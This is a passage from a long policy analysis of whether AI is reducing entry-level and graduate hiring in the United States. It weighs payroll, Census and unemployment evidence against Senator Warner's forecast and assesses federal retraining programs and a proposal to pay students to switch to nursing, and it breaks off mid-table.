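The commission would gather expertise, but employers would not have to give it any information. Its final report would recommend laws on training, unemployment insurance and taxes, among other things. Google, Meta, Microsoft and the policy group SeedAI endorsed the bill. SeedAI said the country needed sober analysis, "not overconfident or alarmist predictions", in *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner. Two weeks later, Warner offered to bet on graduate unemployment of 30 or 35%.

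### One unfilled vacancy

Anyone counting the jobs lost to AI has to decide which losses AI caused. Suppose an insurance company gives a team of ten claims analysts an AI agent in January to draft their reports. In March a junior analyst leaves for another job, and head office tells the manager to see whether AI can cover the gap. By June the other nine are keeping up with the work, so the manager closes the vacancy, and a 22-year-old who would have been hired never hears about the job.

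Whether that graduate missed out on a job because of AI depends on what the company would have done without it. Let's say claims had also fallen that spring, and the finance department had been refusing half of all requests to replace people who left. The manager could honestly say that AI was the reason, because nine people could not have done the work without it, and the finance department could honestly say that it might have refused anyway. If the refusal rate is the only evidence, the best estimate is that AI eliminated half a job. If the agent then helps the company win new customers and hire a salesperson in the autumn, somebody has to decide whether to subtract that new job from the loss.

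The company laid nobody off, so the lost job would not appear in Goldman's count. Under the Clarity Act, it might have to report the loss if "job displacement" includes unfilled jobs, but the figure would still be a guess. Under the Workforce Transparency Act, the Labor Department would at most receive data showing slightly more report-writing in one city.

GovAI, an AI policy research organization, raises the same doubt in *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, its review of six bills from the year to mid-March 2026, including Warner's bills with Hawley and Rounds. It questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to lose their jobs. If Congress misjudges either, it could waste money by overreacting or leave people without help by doing too little.

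Companies could answer simpler questions much more reliably. The insurer knows how many analysts it employs, how old they are, how many it hired this quarter and when it bought the agent. With those facts from thousands of firms, researchers could compare hiring at companies that adopted AI with hiring at similar companies that did not. The comparison would be imperfect, since early adopters may already have been growing faster or cutting costs harder than other firms, but it would not depend on a manager's guess about what would have happened without AI.

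### The July hearing and the state of the bills

Liya Palagashvili of Mercatus, a think tank at George Mason University, recommended that approach at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 29 July 2026. She wanted the government to link companies' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, and to add occupations to the wage records that employers report. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for standard definitions, so that measurements of AI's effects would be comparable. Roll Call covered the discussion in *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

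Senators Jim Banks of Indiana and John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who had both signed Warner's letter, used the hearing to promote their own bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Employers could answer that more easily than how many jobs AI eliminated, but the insurance company would not have to answer it, because leaving one post empty is not a mass layoff.

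The witnesses mostly played down the risk of mass unemployment. Palagashvili said that the data on young workers in the fields most exposed to AI were "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs". Warner's fears also include slower hiring, or "a lot of firms not hiring folks", as he put it in WTOP's *What kind of impact is AI having on jobs right now* (2026). If slower hiring causes most of the damage, a law that mainly counted layoffs would miss most of it.

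Warner's bills were still proposals that summer. The Senate had referred the Workforce Transparency Act to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Warner introduced it. In his floor speech on 21 July, he was still making the case for the Hawley and Rounds bills, according to his office. Any of the three bills that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Even if the next Congress created the commission in its first week, the final report would not be due until February 2028, two months before the deadline for Warner's forecast.

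## Whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring

AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring in some occupations, most clearly in programming, but researchers have not found a rise in graduate unemployment that they can attribute to it. Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, found that economists were less sure of AI's effect than the graduates were.

Warner's fear is hard to test because there is no data on how many people employers would have hired without AI. Researchers have to compare groups of workers instead, and much of their disagreement is about which groups to compare.

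### How the harm would reach new graduates first

*Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), suggests why AI might be good at the routine work that junior professionals do. It distinguishes codified knowledge, which can be taught from a textbook, from tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and from colleagues. A language model learns from text, so it absorbs codified knowledge much more easily. New graduates have just spent four years acquiring codified knowledge and have had little chance to acquire tacit knowledge.

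Managers seem less willing to use AI in place of a junior hire when the work is complex. *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026) describes an experiment in which some managers read about standardized, clearly structured entry-level tasks, while others read about tasks that needed judgment, context and independent problem-solving. Willingness to use AI instead of hiring another junior was 0.54 points lower in the second group, on a five-point scale. The difference is modest, and what managers say in a study may not match what they do with a real vacancy.

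When AI lets a team do the same work with fewer people, not hiring is usually easier for the employer than dismissing staff. The firm pays no severance, keeps the people who know its systems, and can resume hiring the next year. Fairlie and Wu cite earlier research suggesting that firms may cut recruitment before they dismiss anyone.

A small cut in staff can mean a large cut in openings. Suppose a bank employs 100 junior analysts, and 25 of them leave or are promoted each year. If AI lets 90 analysts do the work of 100, the bank can shrink the team without layoffs by hiring 15 people that year instead of 25. The team shrinks by 10%, but openings fall by 40%, and everyone who misses out is a newcomer. New graduates also enter the job market together each summer, so a hiring pause of a few months can affect most of a graduating class.

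If the bank still needs 90 analysts the following year, the drop in openings is temporary. A quarter of the 90 leave, and the bank needs 22 or 23 replacements, almost as many as before. For openings to stay at 15, AI would have to keep reducing the number of analysts the bank needs every year.

Earlier automation did not always harm new workers first. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) contrasts automation in the Netherlands, which displaced people who already had jobs, with industrial robots in Germany, which harmed young people entering the labor market.

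### Why AI could also help beginners

Higher productivity lowers the cost of a product, and customers may then buy so much more of it that the firm needs extra staff. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose AI lets each worker produce *A* times as much and prices fall in proportion. Sales grow by a factor of *A*^*ε*, while each unit takes 1/*A* as much labor, so employment changes by a factor of *A*^(*ε* − 1).

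If AI makes workers 25% more productive, employment falls by about 11% when the elasticity of demand is 0.5, stays the same when it is 1, and rises by 25% when it is 2. Demand for software may well be elastic, since many firms want programs they can't afford. Demand for audits probably isn't, because the law requires them regardless of price.

AI can also make beginners more useful. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), a review of existing studies, cites research in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of novices and less skilled workers much more than that of experienced ones. A new analyst with a good assistant can look up explanations, old analyses and code that used to take months to learn about, and so can do harder work sooner.

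Higher productivity does not guarantee junior workers a job, because a firm may decide that it needs fewer of them. The review also mentions this possibility, and *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* reports that this happened at the firms it covers, where demand shifted away from entry-level programming work even though AI helps novices with individual tasks.

### The payroll evidence

The best-known evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

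Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. It grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. If both groups had started at 100, they would have ended at 89 and 110. The study's headline figure of 19% is how far 89 is below 110. With data through July 2025, the figure was 15%.

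The study found no general loss of jobs. Employment across all ages at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Experienced workers in exposed occupations did about as well as experienced workers elsewhere, which makes an industry slump a less likely explanation for the gap among young workers. A slump in accounting, for example, would presumably hurt accountants of 45 as well as those of 24. The gap among young workers also came from hiring. The rate at which young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs fell at least as much as it did for other young workers.

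Brynjolfsson and colleagues then looked at how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand tasks over to its model Claude or work through them with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's tendency toward handing tasks over. The difference was about four points for those aged 26 to 30 and shrank further with age. The researchers found no such decline where people mainly used Claude to help them work. Interest rates or a tax change would not obviously produce this pattern.

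Base pay for new hires showed no obvious relationship with AI exposure, although one might expect starting salaries for analysts to fall if employers wanted fewer young analysts. Salaries may be slow to adjust. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, controlling for one alternative cause at a time. The table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that have been in the records since 2018. The margins of error are 1.96 times the published standard errors.

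| What the comparison allows for | Employment change relative to the least exposed jobs | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | ±7.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8.0 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 points | ±7.8 |
| How often job advertisements offer remote work | −15.2 points | ±9.0 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | ±10.4 |
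| Interest rates, degrees and remote-work offers together | −8.0 points | ±11.2 |

Controlling for interest rates or remote work alone makes little difference, and excluding technology firms or computer occupations does not remove the gap. Controlling for education cuts the estimate in half. With three controls at once, the estimate is 8 points, and the margin of error includes both no effect and the original 18 points.

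How much this weakens the AI explanation depends on why education matters. If AI replaces knowledge taught in college, controlling for degrees removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as the schooling they missed in the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better.

In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young workers' employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, which poor college teaching can't explain. But in occupations where more than 70% have a degree, young workers' employment fell generally, and exposure made much less difference. The study therefore gives weaker support to Warner's warning, which is about graduates. The smaller difference may be partly because few graduate jobs have low exposure, leaving little to compare the more exposed ones with.

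The timing is also debatable. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* points out that graduates' lead over all workers in employment rate was shrinking before ChatGPT. The lead peaked at 12.1 percentage points in the summer of 2021 and had fallen by 0.6 points when ChatGPT appeared. It fell by another point in the following year, roughly twice as fast as before, though few firms can have reorganized their work around AI by the end of 2023.

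Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and waiters couldn't. They have lost about 30 points since. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, returning the gap to roughly its 2018–19 level by November 2022. A simple return to normal should have stopped there, but these workers then lost about another 17 points.

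ADP's customers may also not be representative of the country. The researchers compared ADP's records with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. Young workers in the most exposed jobs fell behind by 13.2 points in the payroll data but by only 2.2 points in the survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs did a little worse than others in the payroll data and much better in the survey. The Census Bureau changed the survey's population weights in 2024, which may explain some of the difference. The payroll study is probably about right for banks, consultancies and software firms, but probably overstates the harm for the country as a whole.

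In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the August revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". They deserve credit for publishing the checks that weaken their headline finding.

### Evidence from firms and government records

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, from November 2026, comes closer to showing cause and effect. It examines firms that adopted AI programming tools, using a design meant to separate the tools' effect from differences between adopters and other firms. Adopters hired fewer early-career workers from outside. They did not lose or dismiss more existing staff, and they moved people between internal jobs as much as before. Their demand shifted toward people with advanced degrees and more industry experience.

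This is what the mechanism predicts, and it is the best reason to think AI has caused some of the fall in entry-level hiring. But the finding about entry-level engineers is about large firms that adopted AI, and the candidates they turned down may have found technical work elsewhere or joined smaller employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn about such comparisons in general, because firms do not adopt AI at random and researchers measure adoption poorly.

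Government records also show a decline in hiring of young workers. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses records that link employers to their workers, grouped by state and industry. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. These records cover far more of the economy than ADP's payroll data, which partly addresses the worry that ADP's customers may not be representative.

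Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which is a little suspicious because the chatbot could hardly have changed many firms' recruitment plans by the next quarter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list Tucker's paper among those with signs of a divergence before the release. Something else was probably already reducing hiring in the same industries, though AI may have become the cause later.

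Layoffs may also play some part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. Claims data would largely exclude the people Warner worries about most, since graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim benefits.

The largest estimate in the debate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued, according to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*. There are about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with about 33.4 million on that trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since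 April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

The two groups say that these workers are "not being hired in the first place", which is almost exactly Warner's point. Unlike the payroll study, their estimate does not separate the effect of AI from other causes. The 1.5 million includes the effect of anything that slowed growth after 2019, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Finance, information and business services have also been losing jobs since late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), which is too early for AI to have had more than a little to do with the first losses.

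The figure for missing jobs covers people of all ages. The report's separate figure for beginners is much less dramatic. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. If 20% of an industry's postings used to be entry-level, that would mean a fall to between 18.4% and 19.4%. Across the whole economy, the share hardly changed.

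### What the unemployment figures show

If AI were keeping many graduates from finding work, more of them should be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among graduates in the summer of 2026. They chose that summer because they thought it might be the first in which enough employers used AI for the effect to be visible.

Graduates could have a bad summer because the job market is weak for everyone. To account for this, the study measured how much unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 had changed from the four previous summers, then subtracted the change in each of two comparison groups. The first was older graduates, who have the same level of education but already have experience. The second was young people without degrees, who are also new to work but mostly do jobs with less AI exposure. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching did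 not change the result.

There may be a real effect even when a result is not statistically significant. If the survey reached 1,500 of these graduates each summer and 8% were unemployed, the margin of error on the difference between one summer and the average of four earlier ones would be about 1.5 points either way. Subtracting the change in a comparison group, which has its own sampling error, would widen that margin. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that the comparison could easily miss a one-point rise in unemployment but not a five-point rise.

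The choice of earlier summers also matters. If AI had already started to hurt graduates in 2024 and 2025, comparing 2026 with those years would hide some of the damage. Fairlie and Wu acknowledge that choosing a base year is difficult, partly because the pandemic disrupted the obvious candidates. But the base-year problem doesn't support a claim that AI caused a sudden collapse in 2026.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) series compares young graduates with young workers without degrees. On an AI exposure scale where the average occupation scores zero, the graduates average 1.00 and the workers without degrees average −0.61. Unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the last two to three years. If AI were the main cause, it should have risen more among the graduates.

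That is a good argument against AI as the main cause of the recent rise, but a weaker one against AI having any effect. If AI keeps a graduate from getting an office job, the graduate may take a shop job that would otherwise have gone to someone without a degree. AI would then have raised unemployment in a group whose jobs it hardly affects directly. The payroll study also found falling employment in AI-exposed jobs that need no degree, so AI may be hurting some of the comparison group. The same problem affects one of Fairlie and Wu's comparisons, though not the one with older graduates.

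### Remote work and a general shortage of openings

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, according to CBS News' *This is the main reason some college grads are struggling* (2026). Natalia Emanuel, one of the bank's economists, argues that managers find it harder to train beginners remotely and so prefer to hire people who already know the work. She also notes that the rise began before AI was widely used.

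The 64% is a share of a small rise in unemployment. The rate among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, so remote work would explain about 0.4 points of the 0.6-point rise, leaving 0.2 points for everything else, including AI. The figures end in 2025 and average over years when AI was much weaker, so they can't show what happened in 2026.

The effects of AI and remote work on hiring are hard to separate because both affect many of the same jobs. A task that someone can do alone at a computer is often one that a language model can do too. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to argue that it is premature to blame AI for the fall in early-career hiring. When they accounted for remote work, the link between AI exposure and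 employment weakened considerably.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work but got a different result, as the table above shows. They also found the gap in AI-exposed jobs that people can't usually do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Even when they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, or because the two teams defined junior workers differently.

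The timing somewhat favors AI as the explanation, because remote work became common suddenly in 2020 and it is not obvious why it would still be widening the gap in 2026. But when Fairlie and Wu examined whether unemployment had risen more in occupations with greater AI exposure or more opportunity for remote work, they found some evidence of a link only with remote work. The two causes may also reinforce each other, since a manager who finds it tiresome to train a junior employee over video calls has more reason to try an AI agent.

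The other rival explanation is that employers everywhere are hiring less. In the year to April 2022, American employers hired new workers equal to about 4.4% of their workforce each month. In the year to March 2026 the figure was 3.3%, a quarter lower, according to the hiring article in the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) series. Workers are also quitting less, so fewer jobs open up. People looking for a first job notice this much more than people who already have one.

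The institute found that hiring fell further in leisure and hospitality than in the industries where graduates usually work. AI does not do jobs such as waiting tables, so something else must be reducing hiring there. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) similarly notes that seasonal jobs for teenagers became scarcer in sectors that AI barely affects. The information sector, which has lost 8.5% of its jobs since 2023, employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

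Whole industries are too broad to answer this question well, however. A hospital employs both nurses and billing clerks, and a rise in nursing jobs can hide a fall in clerical ones. The institute's breakdown by occupation has the same weakness, because its largest group, "professional and related", includes very different jobs. The payroll study uses much narrower occupational categories. It also found that the gap persists among people aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that need no degree. In both groups, a general hiring slump should affect exposed and unexposed jobs more evenly.

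Weak hiring probably explains most of why the job market is bad for young people in general, but not very well why it is worse for a young bookkeeper than for a young electrician.

### How both sets of findings can be true

Employment can fall in exposed occupations without unemployment rising much, because people who can't get one job usually take another. The payroll figures give a rough estimate of how many did. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 had jobs in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, and 43 had other jobs. By June 2026, the exposed jobs had fallen to about 51 and the others had risen to about 47, for a total of 98.

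A 19% gap therefore corresponds to a net loss of only two jobs in every hundred. The gap looks larger partly because it can count the same person twice. If someone who would have become a claims analyst works at a garden center instead, employment in exposed jobs is one lower and employment in other jobs is one higher. If both missing workers were looking for a job, unemployment in this age group would be about two percentage points higher, which is near the limit of what a survey the size of Fairlie and Wu's could detect. If one of them had gone back to college instead, the increase would be smaller and easy to miss.

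The true loss could be bigger, since employment in some older age groups grew by as much as 11% at the same firms. It could also be smaller, because some of the missing workers may have joined new companies that aren't in the sample.

Graduates who change direction may find work in private education and health services, which employ 21.6% of graduates aged 22 to 27, more than any other sector, and have grown by 11% since 2023, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Others take work that needs no degree, but the institute notes that this was more common as recently as 2017 than it is now.

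National estimates of AI's effect on unemployment are also small. Analysts at Goldman Sachs think AI has raised the rate by 0.1 percentage points, mostly among less experienced workers, according to CBS News. In a labor force of roughly 170 million, that is about 170,000 people. They are spread over many graduating classes and not all of them have degrees, so only a fraction of them come from any one class.

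Researchers can't easily give an AI exposure score to an unemployed graduate who has never had a job, because that person has no occupation. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) gets around this by scoring college majors based on the jobs their graduates used to take. The score still applies to graduates who never find work, and students who chose accounting, for example, before ChatGPT came out could not have been reacting to it.

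AI's effect on hiring may also be delayed. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that companies were cutting. Andreessen has money in the industry and was defending it, but if he is right, AI can't have caused much of the 15% payroll gap that already existed in July 2025. Most of its effect on hiring would still be to come, and the summer of 2026 would have been too early to look for it.

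On the present trend, the net loss of jobs would fall far short of Warner's forecast. The payroll gap grew by four percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026, and at that pace it would reach about 27% in April 2028. If the net loss of jobs grew in proportion, it would rise from two in every hundred to about three.

Warner's warning would require a much more abrupt change, and the example of the bank shows how it might happen. If 25 of the bank's 100 junior analysts leave each year, and one year it finds that 75 can do the work, it would hire nobody that year. Many other employers would have to discover the same thing at about the same time, and the graduates they turned away would have to be unable to find other work.

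## Retraining workers and steering students into health care

Warner has little faith in retraining, the usual answer to the kind of job losses he fears. At the conference he said that with a traditional government training program "we're going to screw it up". Three weeks earlier he had told the Hill and Valley Forum that such programs "have mostly been bullshit", according to Munis.

Warner supports some kinds of training. *Education & Workforce Training*, a page from his office, backs industry certifications and lifelong retraining, and his commission bill with Rounds was partly meant to find ways to strengthen workforce training. The evidence on government programs is somewhat more favorable than his view of them, but very little of it concerns people like the graduates he worries about.

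### How the federal system works

The main federal job training system operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014. Local boards, most of whose members must come from business, decide which services to offer and which kinds of training to fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act and the One-Stop Delivery System*.

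Any adult can get job-search help at one of the system's job centers. Before someone can get training, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adult and Dislocated Worker Activities Under Title I* (2016) requires the center to decide that job-search help alone is unlikely to get them a self-supporting job, or one that pays as well as their last. The person must also be capable of completing a course. WIOA pays only the costs that other grants, such as federal Pell Grants for low-income students, don't cover.

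A laid-off bookkeeper who passes those tests talks to a career planner and chooses a course from a list of state-approved providers. The course must lead to work that exists in her area or somewhere she is willing to move or commute to. The center then pays the provider through a voucher called an Individual Training Account, and the state or local board may cap the voucher's amount.

She has many programs to choose from but little information for comparing them. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) cites earlier research that counted more than 75,000 programs without comparable performance data. It also puts the yearly total at around 200,000 vouchers and $500 million, which works out at $2,500 per voucher. That would pay for a short course but falls far short of the price of a nursing degree.

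This system is a poor fit for a graduate who can't find a first job. The program for dislocated workers mainly serves people who have lost a job, not those looking for their first. The program for adults is open to anyone over 18, but Congress designed it to give priority for training to low-income people, rather than to a jobless 22-year-old with well-off parents. Low-income people make up about 60% of its participants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Service Data for the Adult Activities Program*.

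Congress may change the 2014 act. Two former governors, Bill Haslam of Tennessee and Deval Patrick of Massachusetts, called for an update in March (Fortune, 2026). A House committee had a bill to amend the act, H.R. 8210, on its agenda for 21 April (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

### What the evaluations found

The best evidence on these programs is a randomized trial from just before the 2014 act, when the programs worked in much the same way. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) describes the trial, in which job centers in 28 randomly chosen areas assigned people at random to three groups between November 2011 and April 2013. The basic group could use only services open to everyone, such as job listings. The staff-help group could also get one-on-one assistance, and the voucher group could get all of these services plus money for training.

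The staff-help group earned $3,300 more per person than the basic group over three years, according to employment records, or $7,100 more over 30 months, according to a survey. The gains exceeded the costs for both participants and taxpayers. The effects are surprisingly large, given that the staff-help group received an average of only 27 more minutes of one-on-one assistance, though its members also attended more workshops and took more skills assessments.

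Vouchers produced no measurable gain beyond that from staff help. The voucher group seems to have earned slightly less than the staff-help group during training, and afterwards it only caught up. About one in five of its trainees dropped out, and only 41% of those who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it.

The trial was a weak test of training, so it gives Warner less support than it appears to. Many people in the staff-help group paid for a course themselves or found other funding, so 41% of them trained anyway, compared with 50% of the voucher group. If training raised a person's earnings by $1,500 a quarter, nine extra trainees in every hundred people would raise the voucher group's average by only $135, or about 3% of earnings. The trial could easily have missed a gain of that size. It also took place when unemployment was around 8% and funding for the programs was at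 its lowest in more than a decade.

In March, Warner singled out Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program that offered training and income support to workers who had lost their jobs to imports. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) describes a national study that compared participants with similar displaced workers outside the program. Participants were much less likely to have a job in the first couple of years, and after four years they still earned slightly less. Time in class explains the early loss but not the lower earnings after four years. The people who signed up may have had worse prospects to begin with, in ways the researchers couldn't see.

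The wage insurance in Trade Adjustment Assistance seems to have done better than other parts of the program. It pays older workers some of the difference when they take a lower-paid job, and Jacobs and Canedy cite evidence that it raised both employment and long-term earnings. But it would not help a graduate who has no previous wage to insure.

Training built around a particular industry has a much better record. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of such programs and found that they raised earnings by 12% to 34%, mainly by getting people into better-paid jobs. The programs screened applicants, taught skills for specific occupations that were hiring, and helped with problems outside the classroom.

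Ordinary vouchers often lacked these features. Mathematica concluded that the training did not always match what local employers needed, and only about 20% of the voucher group got any help with expenses such as child care or transport. Employers are most involved in apprenticeships, since the trainee already works for them, and apprenticeships had the best results in Jacobs and Canedy's data. Employers choose their apprentices, though, so some of that success probably reflects who gets in. Apprenticeships also made up only 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24.

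Screening also limits what Congress can learn from the industry trials. They show that training helps people who pass the screening, but not whether it would help everyone else who needs a job. Jacobs's more serious objection is that these programs may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them. If AI cuts a city's openings for junior analysts from 1,000 to 500, an excellent course for analysts will not bring back the other 500.

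### Retraining people whose jobs are exposed to AI

The alternative is to train people for different work, but the federal system does little of this. Jacobs and Canedy examined about 23 million periods of participation in WIOA programs, starting in 2017. Only about 5% included any training. Among participants whose earlier and later jobs were known, 27% went back to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

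Those who did train changed occupations more. Afterwards, 16.1% were truck drivers, 5.2% were registered nurses, 4.8% were practical nurses and 3.1% were medical assistants. About one trainee in eight went into one of those three health care jobs, so the government already does a little of what Warner suggests. Truck driving, the most common job, may not protect workers from AI, because several companies are developing self-driving trucks.

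More than three quarters of trainees earned more after the program than before it. But people often enter training just after their earnings have dropped, and many would have recovered anyway. To help account for this, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, compared each trainee with a similar person who had received only job-search help.

Trainees from jobs with high AI exposure earned about $1,470 more a quarter than the workers they were matched with, a gain about 25% smaller than for trainees from less exposed jobs. The gain was about $1,040 for people who trained for highly exposed occupations. In the latest version of the study, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for workers from exposed jobs had grown from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–24, mostly because more of them were moving into less exposed occupations.

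These results are encouraging, but the main analysis covers only people who had earnings in every quarter studied, and it follows them for just three quarters after the program. Matching also can't account for motivation, and people motivated enough to finish a course might have found better jobs without it. The randomized trial avoids that problem, but its test of training was too weak to contradict the result.

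The timing of the gains is a bigger problem for using training against the crisis Warner expects. In the earlier version of the study, the gains came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of staff and willing to consider people they would normally have turned down. If training helps mainly when employers are struggling to hire, it will help graduates least when jobs are scarce, as Warner forecasts, except in fields that are still short of workers.

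In a video clip on PolitiQuote's *I'm working on how can we end up getting the AI companies*, Warner also says he wants AI companies to help create a five-year transition so that young people leave college with AI skills. The study's finding of a smaller gain for people who aimed at exposed jobs does not necessarily count against this idea, because a job can be highly exposed without the worker having learned to use AI, and much of the training took place before ChatGPT existed. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) only "cautiously" that exposed workers tend to do better by aiming for less exposed jobs, and added that the quality of training varies enormously between centers.

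### The advice to learn a trade

Plumbing and electrical work are among the jobs less exposed to AI, and "learn a trade" has become standard advice to young people worried about the technology. Warner objects that the people who give this advice do not send their own children to trade school. He may have come close to giving the same advice himself in a March talk, where, according to a blogger's paraphrase in Legal Tech Monitor, he suggested that students might move from business courses to nursing and the skilled trades.

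His objection is about the advisers' sincerity, and hypocrites can still give good advice. But well-informed parents' choices for their own children are some evidence of what they believe, and they may be thinking of injuries, status or pay later in life. The same applies to nursing if the senators and executives who recommend it would rather their own children studied business.

*Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) reports that some young people are leaving office work for teaching, health care and the trades, and that the new careers can involve trade-offs. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, about as long as a degree, but it pays a wage from the start. It is therefore a reasonable choice for an 18-year-old but a harder one for a 22-year-old who has just borrowed money for a business degree.

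### Paying freshmen to become nurses

Warner's idea of paying business freshmen to switch to nursing was partly a provocation, but he is probably at least half serious, since he had also raised it in March, when he suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI pay for it. He has since proposed the National Workforce Transition Fund Act, which would create a fund to help workers through the transition.

Nurses are in demand. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 190,000 openings a year for registered nurses over the coming decade, most of them to replace people who retire or change occupation. But Munis put the number of students taking business degrees at 1.63 million, or about 400,000 in each year of college, so nursing could absorb some of them but not most.

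There are far more openings for home health and personal care aides, who typically earn about $35,000 a year and don't need a degree. A graduate who took one of these jobs would be underemployed.

Nursing looks safer from AI than most graduate jobs because so much of it is physical. A language model can write up a patient's notes, but it can't change a dressing or help someone out of bed. Hospitals could still use the time saved on paperwork to give each nurse more patients where the law allows it. California, for example, limits how many patients a nurse can be assigned.

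A 2025 report from Senator Bernie Sanders did include nursing among the skilled jobs that could see significant cuts, according to Fortune. I wouldn't give that much weight, since its estimates came from ChatGPT. A better reason for caution is that health care includes many jobs besides nursing. Billing clerks, for example, work mostly with data and forms. Jacobs and Canedy cite research suggesting that about 40% of WIOA participants end up in low-wage support jobs, such as nursing assistant, which offer little career growth and remain highly vulnerable to automation.

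It is less clear that money would persuade many students to switch. From 2006 to 2011 the federal government offered low-income students up to $4,000 a year in their last two years of college if they studied science, technology or certain foreign languages. Denning and Turley found that the grants raised the share of students in those subjects by about three percentage points at public universities in Texas, but Evans found no effect in Ohio. Warner's payment could be larger and would come earlier, when switching is easier. But students drawn to office work may not want a career caring for sick people, and those who switch only for the money may not finish.

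Even if the payments attracted students, nursing schools would struggle to take them. Schools turned away more than 65,000 qualified applications in 2023, according to the American Association of Colleges of Nursing. The number of people turned away was smaller, since one person can apply to several schools, but many schools are plainly full. They lack teachers, who usually need a graduate degree and can often earn more by working as nurses. They also lack clinical placements, the supervised shifts in hospitals and clinics that students need to qualify. Paying freshmen to apply would not ease either shortage and would add applicants for the same limited places.

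### Illustration 3: what 40,000 switchers would cost

This example uses assumed numbers to show the rough scale. Suppose 70,000 freshmen in one class had already chosen nursing, and about 40,000 more, a tenth of the business students in that class, switched to nursing in return for $10,000 a year over four years.

| Who gets the money | Students paid | Cost per class | Cost per extra nursing student |
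|---|---|---|---|
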